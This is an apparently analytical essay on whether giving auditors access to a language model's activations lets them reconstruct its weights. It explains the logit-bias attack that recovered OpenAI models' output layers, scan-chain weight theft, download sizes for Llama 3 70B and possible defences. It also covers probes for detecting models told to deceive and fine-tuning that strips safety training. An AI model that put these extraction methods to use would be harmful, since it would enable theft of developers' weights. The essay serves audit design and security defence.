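The last of these vectors is 0.4 times the first plus 0.2 times the second. Every other logit vector would also be a weighted sum of the first two, so someone who saw only logits could tell that the hidden state contains two numbers.

If the rows of Q are logit vectors and the rows of H are the hidden states that produced them, then Q = HW, where W is the model's output weight matrix. For a model of width d, the rank of Q can't exceed d, and it reaches d once the prompts are numerous and varied enough. Rounding adds small errors in every direction, which can raise the measured rank above d, so Carlini and colleagues computed the singular values of Q and estimated the width as the number of values before the sharpest drop. The estimate was within one of the true width on five of six open models, which ranged from GPT-2 XL to LLaMA 65B.

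The exception was GPT-2 small, where they found 757 dimensions instead of 768. They examined the model's last hidden states on 10,000 queries and found that only 757 directions were in use at the default precision. In 64-bit precision, the remaining directions varied, but far less than the others. An observer who regressed GPT-2's logits on its hidden states would therefore get poor estimates of the response in about 11 directions, unless they could read the values very precisely.

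The singular value decomposition also gives most of the output matrix. It writes Q as UΣVᵀ, where Σ is a diagonal matrix of the singular values and the columns of U and V are perpendicular vectors of length one. Keep the d largest singular values and multiply both sides of HW = UΣVᵀ by Uᵀ:

ΣVᵀ = (UᵀH)W = GW.

The attacker can compute the left-hand side, and so knows W up to an unknown d × d matrix, G. In the example, the attacker could take (4, 5, 1) and (7, 0, 3) as the rows of the output matrix and (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the corresponding hidden states. These choices would reproduce every logit, but the rows would be mixtures of the true rows.

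Collecting more logits doesn't uniquely determine the output matrix W. Carlini and colleagues proved that symmetries of the residual stream allow transformers with different output matrices to give identical logits. Seeing the hidden states H as well removes the ambiguity. Someone who has them can calculate the transformation G = UᵀH and undo it, or skip the decomposition and regress the logits Q on H to get W directly.

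Low-precision weights might offer another way to find G. If a company stores each weight in 4 or 8 bits, only the right G would give every weight an allowed value. But searching for such a matrix is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. An observer who can read the hidden states doesn't need to do this search.

Logits can also reveal part of the architecture. If a model uses LayerNorm, subtracting the average logit vector from every logit vector lowers their rank by one, because LayerNorm's outputs are constant along one direction. The rank does not drop if the model uses RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues confirmed this difference on open models, then used it to detect LayerNorm in two OpenAI models.

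### The attack on OpenAI's models

OpenAI's interface returned only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers used this bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token. Differences between log-probabilities equal differences between logits, so subtracting the bias gave each token's logit relative to the reference token's. By repeating this for the other tokens, they could assemble the whole logit vector.

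| Model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the output matrix | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |

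OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. (The paper's text says that extracting the whole layer worked on all five models, but its table of results marks the last three as not attempted, to protect the weights.)

The errors are root-mean-square averages. The paper's baseline is a randomly initialised matrix, which would be off by about 0.02 per weight, 40 times the error for ada and 29 times that for babbage. Before comparing, the researchers chose the G that brought their matrix closest to OpenAI's, which a real attacker couldn't do. Choosing G can't explain the close match, because G has only 1,024 free numbers for each row of ada's matrix, and each row has far more entries, one for every token in the vocabulary.

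This is the best evidence that linear outputs leak parameters in practice, but they leaked only a small part of each model. In LLaMA 65B, which has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the output matrix contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover weights beyond the last layer, because the rest of the model is nonlinear. Nonlinearity is much less of an obstacle to someone who can read activations inside each block.

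### What the interfaces return now

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after learning of the attack, to block it or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested defences including removing the bias option and refusing requests that combine biases with log-probabilities, since having both made the attack ten times cheaper. The attack still worked with biases alone, because an attacker can find how much bias a token needs to become the model's first choice. The best version of this biases-only attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the attack that used log-probabilities.

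Developers report that many newer models return less information. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", a group that includes most of the GPT-5 series. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting log-probabilities from both models by turning reasoning off. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* reports that the older GPT-4.1 nano accepted a request for the 20 most likely tokens. According to *openai chat completions*, an unofficial reference for programmers, OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject logit biases.

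Google introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models in July 2025, as Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Users later complained in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had stopped working for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer could get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from 3.6 Flash. Fear of extraction is only one possible reason for these changes.

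Log-probabilities without logit biases aren't enough for the original attack. It needs at least as many logits per prompt as the model's hidden dimension, which is in the thousands for a large model. The top 20 tokens provide too few, and they differ from prompt to prompt.

### Reading activations from a chip

Hardware can expose activations even if the software doesn't. Chip designers link a chip's registers into scan chains so that, in test mode, a technician can shift out the registers' contents one bit at a time and check for faults. On a chip that runs a neural network, some of those registers hold activations. *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain* (Potluri and Aysu, 2021) describes the first attack that uses scan chains to recover a network's weights. The attacker works for a chip-testing company, knows the network's architecture, chooses the inputs and reads each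 layer's output after the activation function.

The networks used ReLU, so a unit's weights can be measured only while its output is above zero. In one of the paper's examples, a first-layer unit has a bias of −0.0236 and a weight of 0.0385 on the only nonzero input. Its output stays at zero until that input passes 0.61. From there, raising the input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.00385, and dividing 0.00385 by 0.1 gives the weight. For later layers, a constraint solver searches for an input that activates just one unit in the preceding layer, so that any change in a next-layer unit comes through a single weight.

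Potluri and Aysu tested their attack on six networks with between 210 and 100,480 parameters. On the largest, it took about 43,000 queries, and the worst error in any parameter was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, which used only final outputs, took about 3 million queries on a network of the same design, with a worst error of about 10⁻⁹. The attacker could choose inputs freely in both cases, so most of the difference comes from access to the output of each layer.

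Jiang and colleagues inverted their networks' sigmoid function and then solved for the weights by least squares, instead of searching for them one at a time. Their largest network had 784 inputs, 2,048 hidden units and 10 outputs, or about 1.6 million weights. The regression needed 2,049 queries, compared with about 3.3 million for Potluri and Aysu's method. The copies from both methods recognised 97.9 per cent of the test digits, the same as the original.

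The older method did badly on deeper networks, where the solver often found no suitable input. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, five of its 14 copies recognised only about one digit in ten, which is no better than guessing. Twelve of the regression copies matched the original's accuracy, and the other two fell short by 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues report accuracies rather than errors in the weights, so the precision of their copies can't be compared with Potluri and Aysu's.

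They also tested defences that clean up images before the network processes them. When the images were smoothed, the copies scored less than half a percentage point below the originals. Rounding pixels to a few shades of grey hindered the attack more, because it turned the attacker's small inputs into zeros, but larger inputs still produced usable copies. These defences were designed to stop doctored images from fooling the network, and they don't hide the activations.

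Both teams simulated the chips in software and used 64-bit numbers, which favour the attacker. A remote auditor wouldn't have access to a chip's test port, but could do the same calculation with activations received over a network. The chip experiments therefore support the argument that the number of queries depends on layer width rather than the number of weights, at least for small networks with exact readings.

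### Services that share activations

Researchers can already read and change the activations of very large models over the internet. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University developed with funding from the US National Science Foundation, runs models on shared machines, and users write experiments with a library called NNsight. According to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the library turns an experiment into a list of operations, which the server carries out while the model runs. The server then returns only the values the user asked to save.

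The library gives access to the inputs, outputs and gradients of every component in the network. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, receives the prompt "The truth is the". Setting three numbers in the input to a feed-forward layer's last matrix to 10 reverses the meaning of the answer, for example from "truth" to "lie". A user could just as easily insert vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere at that point and read off the matrix from the outputs, so NDIF already provides the most revealing kind of intervention access.

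NDIF can let users read activations because the models' weights are public. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J-6B and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell, and the service can load other open models on request. NDIF also offers versions of DeepSeek-R1. People use the service because they lack the hardware to run these models themselves. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B fills about 810 gigabytes, more than any single graphics card can hold. Reconstructing its weights from activations would be slower than downloading them from Meta.

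According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users must be in education or research and have a US affiliation or collaborator. They also need the model provider's authorisation, which providers manage through Hugging Face. Experiments use a copy of the parameters, so one user can't alter the model for everyone else. None of these rules needs to stop users from reconstructing weights, so NDIF's record can't show whether a similar interface would protect a closed model's weights.

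Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their service gives no access to models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but they think companies could technically adopt the system while keeping their parameters secret. If companies do so, Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, proposes contracts that forbid weight extraction and limits on how much data can leave the servers. He argues that legitimate users need to download very little because NNsight runs the analysis next to the model. Extracting a very large model would then take all users' combined bandwidth for many months or years, which a watchful provider would notice.

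Among the systems Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the nearest counterpart for closed models is Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic. It lets the company's researchers inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster. Each user needs a separate copy of the model because Garçon runs whatever code they write. NDIF describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as black boxes to the public, since users can neither observe nor change the internal computation.

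No one appears to have publicly reported rebuilding a closed model's weights from its activations. This is weak evidence that it can't be done, because hardly any outsiders have had access to a closed model's activations.

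## How much data a reconstruction needs, and what limits on access do

Reconstructing a large model takes about ten thousand times more data than an auditor needs to train a lie-detection probe. A developer could therefore limit how much data auditors take away, or which activations they see, and still let them do useful work.

### The size of a full recording

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, is large enough to show the difference. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it has 80 blocks, a width of 8,192 and a feed-forward width of 28,672. Each block has 64 query heads, which share 8 key and value heads. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists 128 numbers per head for the later Llama 3.1 version, so keys and values are each 1,024 numbers wide. The feed-forward layer has two input matrices and one output matrix, like the blocks that Shi and Fu attacked.

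Suppose an interface returns the input and output of every linear layer. For each token, a block supplies six vectors of full width: the two normalised inputs, the queries, the joined outputs of the heads, and what attention and the feed-forward layer add to the stream. It also supplies the keys, the values and the two hidden feed-forward vectors:

6 × 8,192 + 2 × 1,024 + 2 × 28,672 = 108,544 numbers.

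The sum leaves out the input to the last feed-forward matrix, because the observer can compute it from the two hidden vectors. That matrix has the widest input, so the observer needs at least 28,672 tokens. At two bytes per number, the recording comes to

108,544 × 80 × 28,672 × 2 ≈ 498 billion bytes,

or about 0.5 terabytes. The weights themselves take about 141 gigabytes. With 16 times the minimum number of tokens, the margin used in the attack on shuffled activations, the recording grows to about 8 terabytes.

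By contrast, 3,000 vectors from one read site take 49 megabytes. That is as much as Goyal and colleagues used from any one layer, because they averaged the activations over each reply's tokens to get one vector per reply.

The larger recordings are still easy to download. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, 0.5 terabytes takes about 11 hours and 8 terabytes about a week. Bau's estimate that extraction would take months or years may hold for a much larger model on a shared research service, but for a model of this size, a developer would have to limit downloads deliberately to make extraction take that long.

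An observer could also reconstruct the weights from less than 0.5 terabytes. A matrix with d inputs and p outputs requires d tokens, whose outputs contain d × p numbers, exactly as many as the matrix has weights. The rest of the recording consists of inputs, and of extra tokens for matrices that don't need all 28,672. An observer who solves for the layers in order can compute each layer's inputs from the prompts and the layers already solved, and download only the outputs. For Llama's blocks, this comes to 68.5 billion numbers, or 137 gigabytes, so a cap of 300 gigabytes would stop the full recording but not this smaller one. However, errors in the early layers then affect the later ones.

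### The information limit

No method can reduce the download indefinitely. A download of n bits has only 2ⁿ possible values, and a given reconstruction method turns each value into one model, so n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ models. An exact copy therefore can't contain more information than the observer downloaded plus what they already knew.

A model's weights contain less information than their file size suggests. *ZipServ* (2026) examined three language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, stored in bfloat16. Eight of the 16 bits in each weight encode its order of magnitude, but a few orders of magnitude are so common that these eight bits carry only 2.57 to 2.74 bits of information. Each weight therefore carries about 10.6 bits in total. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) describes a format that stores language models without loss at about 70 per cent of their original size. If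 Llama 3 70B's weights follow the same pattern, an exact copy would fit into 93 to 99 gigabytes, and any further regularity in the weights would reduce this.

The observer's prior knowledge can matter much more. Suppose a company has adapted Llama 3 70B by adding a product of two thin matrices, each 16 numbers wide, to every matrix in the blocks. The thin matrices have 207 million weights in total, or 0.4 gigabytes. Anyone can download the other weights from Meta, so even a cap of one gigabyte wouldn't rule out an exact copy.

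The limit is also a poor guide to approximate copies. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how thieves who have broken into a server could use compression to smuggle out the weights. The researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to 1.15 bits per weight. (The paper calls this 16-fold compression, but 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14.) They then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the original training data. The copy scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original. It was worse at predicting web text, with a perplexity about 50 per cent higher. A seven-billion-parameter model lost five points on MMLU even at three bits per weight, though it received only 50 million tokens of training after compression.

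At 1.15 bits per weight, Llama 3 70B would take 10 gigabytes. Brown and colleagues suggest it might compress to a tenth of a bit per weight, or less than a gigabyte. They based this estimate on the error in the compressed weights and did not fully evaluate the resulting model.

| Data for Llama 3 70B | Size |
|---|---|
| 3,000 vectors from one read site | 49 MB |
| Additions 16 numbers wide to every matrix in the blocks | 0.4 GB |
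| Weights at 1.15 bits each | 10 GB |
| Weights compressed without loss | 93 to 99 GB |
| Weights at 16 bits each | 141 GB |
| Inputs and outputs of every linear layer, 28,672 tokens | 498 GB |
| The same for 16 times as many tokens | 8 TB |

The thieves Brown and colleagues describe have the weights and can compress them before sending them. An auditor who downloads raw activations doesn't have the weights to compress, so a 10-gigabyte recording wouldn't necessarily give them a 10-gigabyte copy. With fewer tokens than a full reconstruction needs, they might still get a rough copy, as Jiang and colleagues did with 550 inputs instead of 785. No one appears to have measured how small a recording of a language model can be and still yield a usable copy.

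### Caps on tokens and bytes

A cap on the number of queries would achieve little, so the developer has to limit tokens or bytes instead. Llama 3.1 70B has the same dimensions as Llama 3 70B and accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, which means a single prompt could supply all 28,672 tokens.

With a cap of 3,000 tokens, an observer could learn a full-width layer's response in at most 3,000 of its 8,192 input directions. Those might include most of the directions that matter for ordinary text, so the cap rules out an exact copy but perhaps not a useful one. A byte cap works regardless of which sites the observer reads. One gigabyte is only 0.7 per cent of the size of Llama's weights, but it would hold 20 sets of 3,000 vectors.

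Caps restrict auditors more when they don't yet know where to look. An auditor would need about 10 gigabytes to read every token of 3,000 replies, each 200 tokens long, at one site. Reading the stream before the first block and after each of the 80 blocks would take nearly 800 gigabytes, more than the recording for a reconstruction.

A cap for each user fails if users pool their downloads. Brown and colleagues calculate the number of days a theft takes as

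T = Mc / (ENs),

where M is the model's size in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the bits each account receives per day, N the number of accounts and s the fraction of those bits that can carry hidden data. They assume a model with 1.8 trillion weights, ten pages of text per account per day, and hidden data in a tenth of the bits. By this formula, one account would need more than three million years to smuggle out the uncompressed weights. With 200,000 accounts it would take 16 years, and with 32-fold compression as well, about six months. If the developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day, compression raises the thieves' chance of success from 0.2 to 83 per cent.

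These calculations model theft from a public service and do not test caps on auditors. An audit involves far fewer people, and the developer knows their names, so it is easier to prevent them from pooling their downloads. But the developer has to add up the downloads of all auditors, in all sessions, for as long as the weights stay the same.

Brown and colleagues also mention a proposal to limit a server's total output to what its customers need, and to compress replies so that the limit can be lower. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its replies succinctly before compressing them, which reduced the replies to about 3 per cent of their original size. Raw activations are far larger than text, so an auditor who downloads them would need a separate allowance.

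### Hiding part of the computation

If the interface hides either the input or the output of every linear layer, the observer has no complete pair of X and Y for a regression. Hiding a vector doesn't help, however, if the observer can compute it from what the interface returns. For example, if an interface hides Llama's normalised vectors but returns the residual stream, the observer can normalise the stream and merge the learned scaling factors into the next matrix.

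Even if the interface also hid the stream, returning the two hidden feed-forward vectors would still expose information about the weights. As in GPT-2, enough readings would reveal the input matrices up to an unknown change of basis, here a single 8,192 × 8,192 matrix. That matrix has 67 million entries, compared with 470 million in the two input matrices, so only about a seventh of the unknowns would remain. Carlini and colleagues tested this algebra on output layers, but its application to hidden feed-forward vectors is still theoretical. Hiding the stream would also seriously hamper auditors, who would lose access to the activations that Goyal and colleagues probe for signs of lying.

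Auditors lose less if the interface returns only the stream between blocks. They can train such probes at any depth, but they can't see which tokens a head attends to or which hidden units are active. The observer can no longer use regression on the blocks and has to train substitutes for them. Each of Llama's blocks has 856 million weights, and a token gives 8,192 numbers at the block's output, so the observer needs 104,448 tokens to have at least as many equations as unknowns. Recording the stream for that many tokens takes about 139 gigabytes, roughly the size of the weights. Training would probably require much more data, but no experiment has established how much. If the interface also returns logits, the observer can still recover the output matrix by regression, which is about 1.5 per cent of Llama's weights.

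### Returning scores instead of activations

A developer could also run the auditor's probe alongside the model and return only the probe's scores. Yes-or-no scores for 3,000 replies take up 375 bytes, too few to hold a useful part of a large model's weights.

This protection depends on limiting the number of scores. If auditors can choose any linear probe and get its exact score, a probe with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere returns one number from the activation vector, and 8,192 such probes return the whole vector. If they can submit general programs, a program could solve for the weights on the developer's servers, compress them and send them out disguised as scores. Chen and Fan's attack recovered an image classifier from outputs that were only class labels, although it needed hundreds of millions of queries and permission to shift activations. So the developer still needs a byte cap,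 but it can be much lower than a cap on raw activations.

As a compromise, the developer can return a summary of each vector. Goyal and colleagues' probes used a random projection to reduce each averaged vector to 256 numbers. If the developer applied the projection before sending the data, 3,000 vectors would take 1.5 megabytes instead of 49. For a layer with output XW, an observer who sees the output only through a projection P can learn WP but not the rest of W. The developer has to use the same projection every time, since 32 different ones could together reveal all 8,192 dimensions. Averaging over tokens doesn't protect the weights in this way, because the average input and average output of a linear layer still satisfy the layer's equation.

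With scores alone, auditors have to decide in advance what to measure and can't look through the activations for something unexpected. They also have to trust that the developer ran the probe on the right activations. In another of Goyal and colleagues' experiments, a simulated developer sometimes answered a query with a small classifier's response to a different input. A probe given only the predicted class did no better than chance at detecting the substitution. It did better when also given the raw score and the hidden layers.

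Charnock and colleagues recommend interfaces that keep the parameters on the developer's servers, along with temporary accounts and logs of what auditors do. They did not test whether these measures prevent reconstruction. They also discuss secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments that could let auditors analyse a model without exposing sensitive information. They say these tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

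### Rounding and noise

Moderate rounding did not stop the attack in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, which recovered weights when the server kept 14, 16 or 18 binary digits after the point. A developer could round more coarsely or add random noise to every number it returns.

If the noise is independent each time, repeated queries average it out, as they did with BAYHENN's random weights. Averaging 100 readings of the same prompt reduces the noise tenfold in both a layer's inputs and its outputs. Reducing the input noise also removes most of the bias it causes. But 100 repetitions of the 0.5-terabyte recording would take 50 terabytes, so noise is much more useful with a byte cap than alone.

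The developer could instead add the same noise whenever the observer repeats a prompt, so that repeating it gives no new information. The observer would then have to use different prompts, which would average out the errors in the outputs but not remove the bias caused by noisy inputs.

Noise should harm an auditor's probe less than it harms reconstruction. A linear probe reads the activations along a single direction. If each coordinate has independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, the noise along that direction is also 0.1, however wide the model is, and averaging over a 200-token reply reduces it to about 0.007. If lies and honest replies differed by 1 along that direction, the noise would hardly affect the probe. Reconstruction also depends on directions in which the activations barely vary, and there the same noise could hide almost all of the variation. This comparison is a calculation,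 and a developer would have to test it on a real model before choosing a noise level.

### Changing the basis between sessions

A developer could rotate the activations differently in each session, so that matrices solved in one session are incompatible with those from another. Long and colleagues estimate that changing the basis every 30 seconds in a billion-parameter model would increase response time by about 3 per cent, network traffic by 0.1 per cent and graphics-card memory by 10 per cent. They ran their experiments on single machines, so the overhead could differ in a real service.

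This defense does not stop an observer who records enough data in one session to recover a complete, rotated model. For Llama, a single long prompt could provide enough. To prevent this, the developer would have to limit each session to less data than a reconstruction needs.

Even then, an observer could repeat some prompts in both sessions and solve for the matrix that maps one session's activations to the other's. At a width of 8,192, this takes 8,192 tokens with linearly independent activations, or 134 megabytes per session for one read site. Long and colleagues did not run this attack, but it would be practical for auditors, who choose their prompts and may have to repeat them to check a result.

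Brown and colleagues tested a related defence that keeps changing the query and key matrices without changing their product. An attacker can use the singular value decomposition of that product to convert different versions to a common form. A few tens of training steps then made one recovered layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model useful again. Repairing the whole model after treating every layer this way was much harder, so the attack only partly defeated the defence.

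The rotation also makes a probe from one session useless in the next. The auditor could retrain it or ask the developer to convert it. If the auditor instead used repeated prompts to work out the conversion, they would have the matrix needed to join the two recordings.

### Working on site

A company could require auditors to work at its offices, on its own machines. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use, including review rooms, escorts, staff screening and a ban on wireless connections from outside devices. Auditors could then explore raw activations freely, because the company would control what they took away. The evidence for this comes from experience with other kinds of confidential material, not from a test with activations.

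On-site work prevents anonymous users from pooling downloads, but it gives auditors physical access. Brown and colleagues' calculations don't cover insiders who copy data to a USB drive, and a portable drive can hold the whole 0.5-terabyte recording. A limit on network traffic wouldn't apply to this copying, so the company would also have to control storage devices.

Limits on access reduce auditors' time and independence. After the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. According to Charnock and colleagues, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company could allow that much time on site, but its staff would have to supervise the auditors throughout.

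## What auditors gain from activations and from the weights

Restricting access protects a developer but limits what auditors can learn, so it matters which questions they can answer at each level of access. Some questions require only recorded activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users' opinions. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Test prompts can reveal differences but can't rule them out. If a classifier trained on the activations couldn't predict whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats both alike.

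A failed classifier wouldn't prove that the activations lack information about the user's politics, because a better classifier might find it. If the classifier succeeds, the auditor still has to intervene, as with the lie probe, to learn whether the model acts on that information. For example, they could replace the part of the activations that differs between the two groups with its average and see whether the answers change.

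Changing activations also helps auditors search for failures. Activations vary continuously, so an auditor can use gradients to find which small change would most increase the chance of a harmful reply. Prompts can't be changed by such small amounts because text consists of separate tokens. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which resistance to attacks on activations was a good sign of resistance to hostile inputs, but those studies tested image models. Such an attack can also produce vectors that no prompt would produce, so the failure it finds might never occur in use.

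### What the weights add

Someone with the weights can do all of this, and can also retrain the model, delete parts of it, or compare two versions number by number. Retraining matters to auditors because developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the underlying ability. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. An auditor can use the same method to find out what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards.

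A developer can offer fine-tuning without handing over the weights, however. OpenAI did so for GPT-3.5, whose customers could submit training data and use the resulting model through an interface. An auditor who can read and change activations can even imitate an edit to the weights. To see how a layer would behave with the matrix W + Δ instead of W, they use the fact that

x(W + Δ) = xW + xΔ,

so they only have to read x and add xΔ to the layer's output. In the layer whose matrix has rows (2, −1) and (1, 3), changing the −1 to 0 adds (0, 1) to the output for the input (1, 2), which becomes (4, 6) instead of (4, 5).

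If the interface also returns gradients, the auditor can fine-tune the model in this way. Let Δ = AB, where A and B are thin matrices that the auditor keeps, and let g be the gradient of the training loss at the layer's output. For one token, the gradients for A and B are

xᵀgBᵀ and (xA)ᵀg.

Neither formula contains W, so the auditor can train A and B without knowing the layer's weights. Sending activations back and forth for every token would be slow, but the developer could run the same calculation on its own servers.

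The main advantage of having the weights is independence from the developer. A company that runs the interface can see the auditors' tests, and Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors with their own copy of the weights can keep their tests secret and repeat an audit after the company has withdrawn the model. Charnock and colleagues consider lasting access to the same version important for independent replication, though a developer could provide this through an interface by keeping old versions available.

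A copy of the weights omits the filters and other software around the model in a commercial service, and the auditor still has to check that customers receive the same version. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that companies constantly adjust their models and software, so an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What the developer loses control of |
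|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Whether the activations carry information about a behaviour | The recordings, which may be enough to reconstruct weights |
| Changing activations | Whether that information affects the behaviour, and whether small internal changes cause failures | The recordings and, during the session, the model's safeguards |
| Weights | All of this, plus the results of any editing or retraining, without the developer's help or knowledge | The model itself, including who runs it, alters it or passes it on |

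Charnock and colleagues describe a malicious evaluator who uses a version of the model without refusals to help with a cyberattack. The developer could cut off the evaluator's access if the model ran on the developer's servers, but not if the evaluator had a copy of the weights.

### Three audits with different levels of access

Goyal and colleagues measured how much reading activations helps auditors. They gave simulated auditors different levels of access, numbers of queries and probe sizes, and ran each combination 64 times with different random choices. Besides lie detection, they tested two tasks on small classifiers that took five numbers as input and had three hidden layers.

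In one task, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 classifiers with gaps of different sizes and allowed between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. For all but the smaller probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the raw score and the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is defined by the classifier's predictions, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate two averages.

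The other task was the substitution test mentioned earlier, in which a developer sometimes reported the response to a different input. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes that saw only the predicted class scored about 0.50, however many queries they had. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably retains details of the input that later layers discard.

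In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The fairness results suggest that outputs can be enough for auditing a property of the outputs themselves, but the predicted class alone was useless in the manipulation task.

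An auditor with the weights could detect the substitution without a probe by running the query on their own copy and comparing the results. Part of the weights might be enough for a limited check. In GPT-2, the two embedding tables determine the first state of the residual stream for any prompt, so an auditor who had them could tell whether a reading of that state belonged to the right prompt. This would catch a developer that ran the wrong prompt, but not one that combined a correct first reading with later readings from another run. Casper and colleagues think sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose a significant security risk.

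### Detecting lies in larger models

The lie-detection test used language models of a more realistic size. Users asked them whether simple statements were true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. A system prompt, an instruction hidden from the user, told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The table gives average AUROC for the largest probes. Each level of access includes everything to its left, and "one hidden layer" means the layer nearest the output among those the researchers used.

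| Model | Reply text, 3,000 replies | Plus word probabilities, 3,000 replies | Plus one hidden layer, 100 replies | Plus one hidden layer, 3,000 replies | Plus all six hidden layers, 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

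On average across the four models, the first hidden layer added 0.13 and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Only Mistral gained much from the deeper layers. Whether a hidden layer helped more than extra data also depended on the model. For Qwen, 100 replies with one hidden layer were far better than 3,000 with none. For Mistral, the 3,000 replies were better, and for Gemma there was almost no difference.

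The comparison may have unfairly favored the hidden layers. The researchers didn't show the system prompt to the probe, but it was in the model's context when they recorded the activations. A probe might therefore have detected the instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that what the probes learned may partly reflect this prompt.

Their results on other kinds of lie support this concern. With full access and 3,000 replies, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on new kinds. In one test, models gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from users who had stated a harmful purpose. Going from word probabilities to all the hidden layers lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.49 for Llama and from 0.56 to 0.47 for Mistral, slightly worse than guessing in both cases. On average, more training data also made the probes with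 hidden layers a little worse on new kinds of lie.

Activations still helped with some of the new lies. When models falsely claimed not to know an answer, the score for Qwen rose from 0.63 with the reply text alone to 0.87 with full access, and the score for Mistral rose from 0.41 to 0.68. When Gemma described itself as the opposite of what it normally claimed to be, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.79. These figures are lower bounds on what full access can achieve, since a better method might get more out of the same activations. But they show that an auditor can't assume a probe that works on one kind of lie will work on another.

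### Whether a lie-detection audit reveals even one layer

The recordings used in these lie-detection audits would not be enough to determine the weights of even one linear layer. The audits averaged activations over tokens, so an audit of 3,000 replies kept at most 3,000 vectors from each of six depths in the network. Even with the matching outputs of a linear layer, an auditor could use these vectors to work out the layer's response in at most 59 per cent of the input directions in Mistral, where each vector has 5,120 numbers, and 37 per cent in Llama. With only the 256-number projections that the probes received, these figures would fall to 5 and 3 per cent.

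The sites were also unsuitable for regression. All six were in the residual stream between blocks, and the two closest together in Llama were two blocks apart. The word probabilities were summarized as eight numbers per reply, such as their average and minimum, so the auditor couldn't solve for the output layer either. The six sites gave 4.6 million numbers for 3,000 replies, far fewer than the 67 million weights in the query matrix of just one of Llama's 80 blocks.

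This protection comes from averaging and projecting the activations, so an interface that returned every token's full vector would provide much less. If each reply were 25 tokens long, 3,000 replies would supply 75,000 vectors per site, more than the 28,672 needed for Llama's widest layer. Those vectors might still miss many directions, because the replies covered fewer than 500 short statements on six topics. But a developer shouldn't rely on an auditor's choice of prompts to keep the weights secret.

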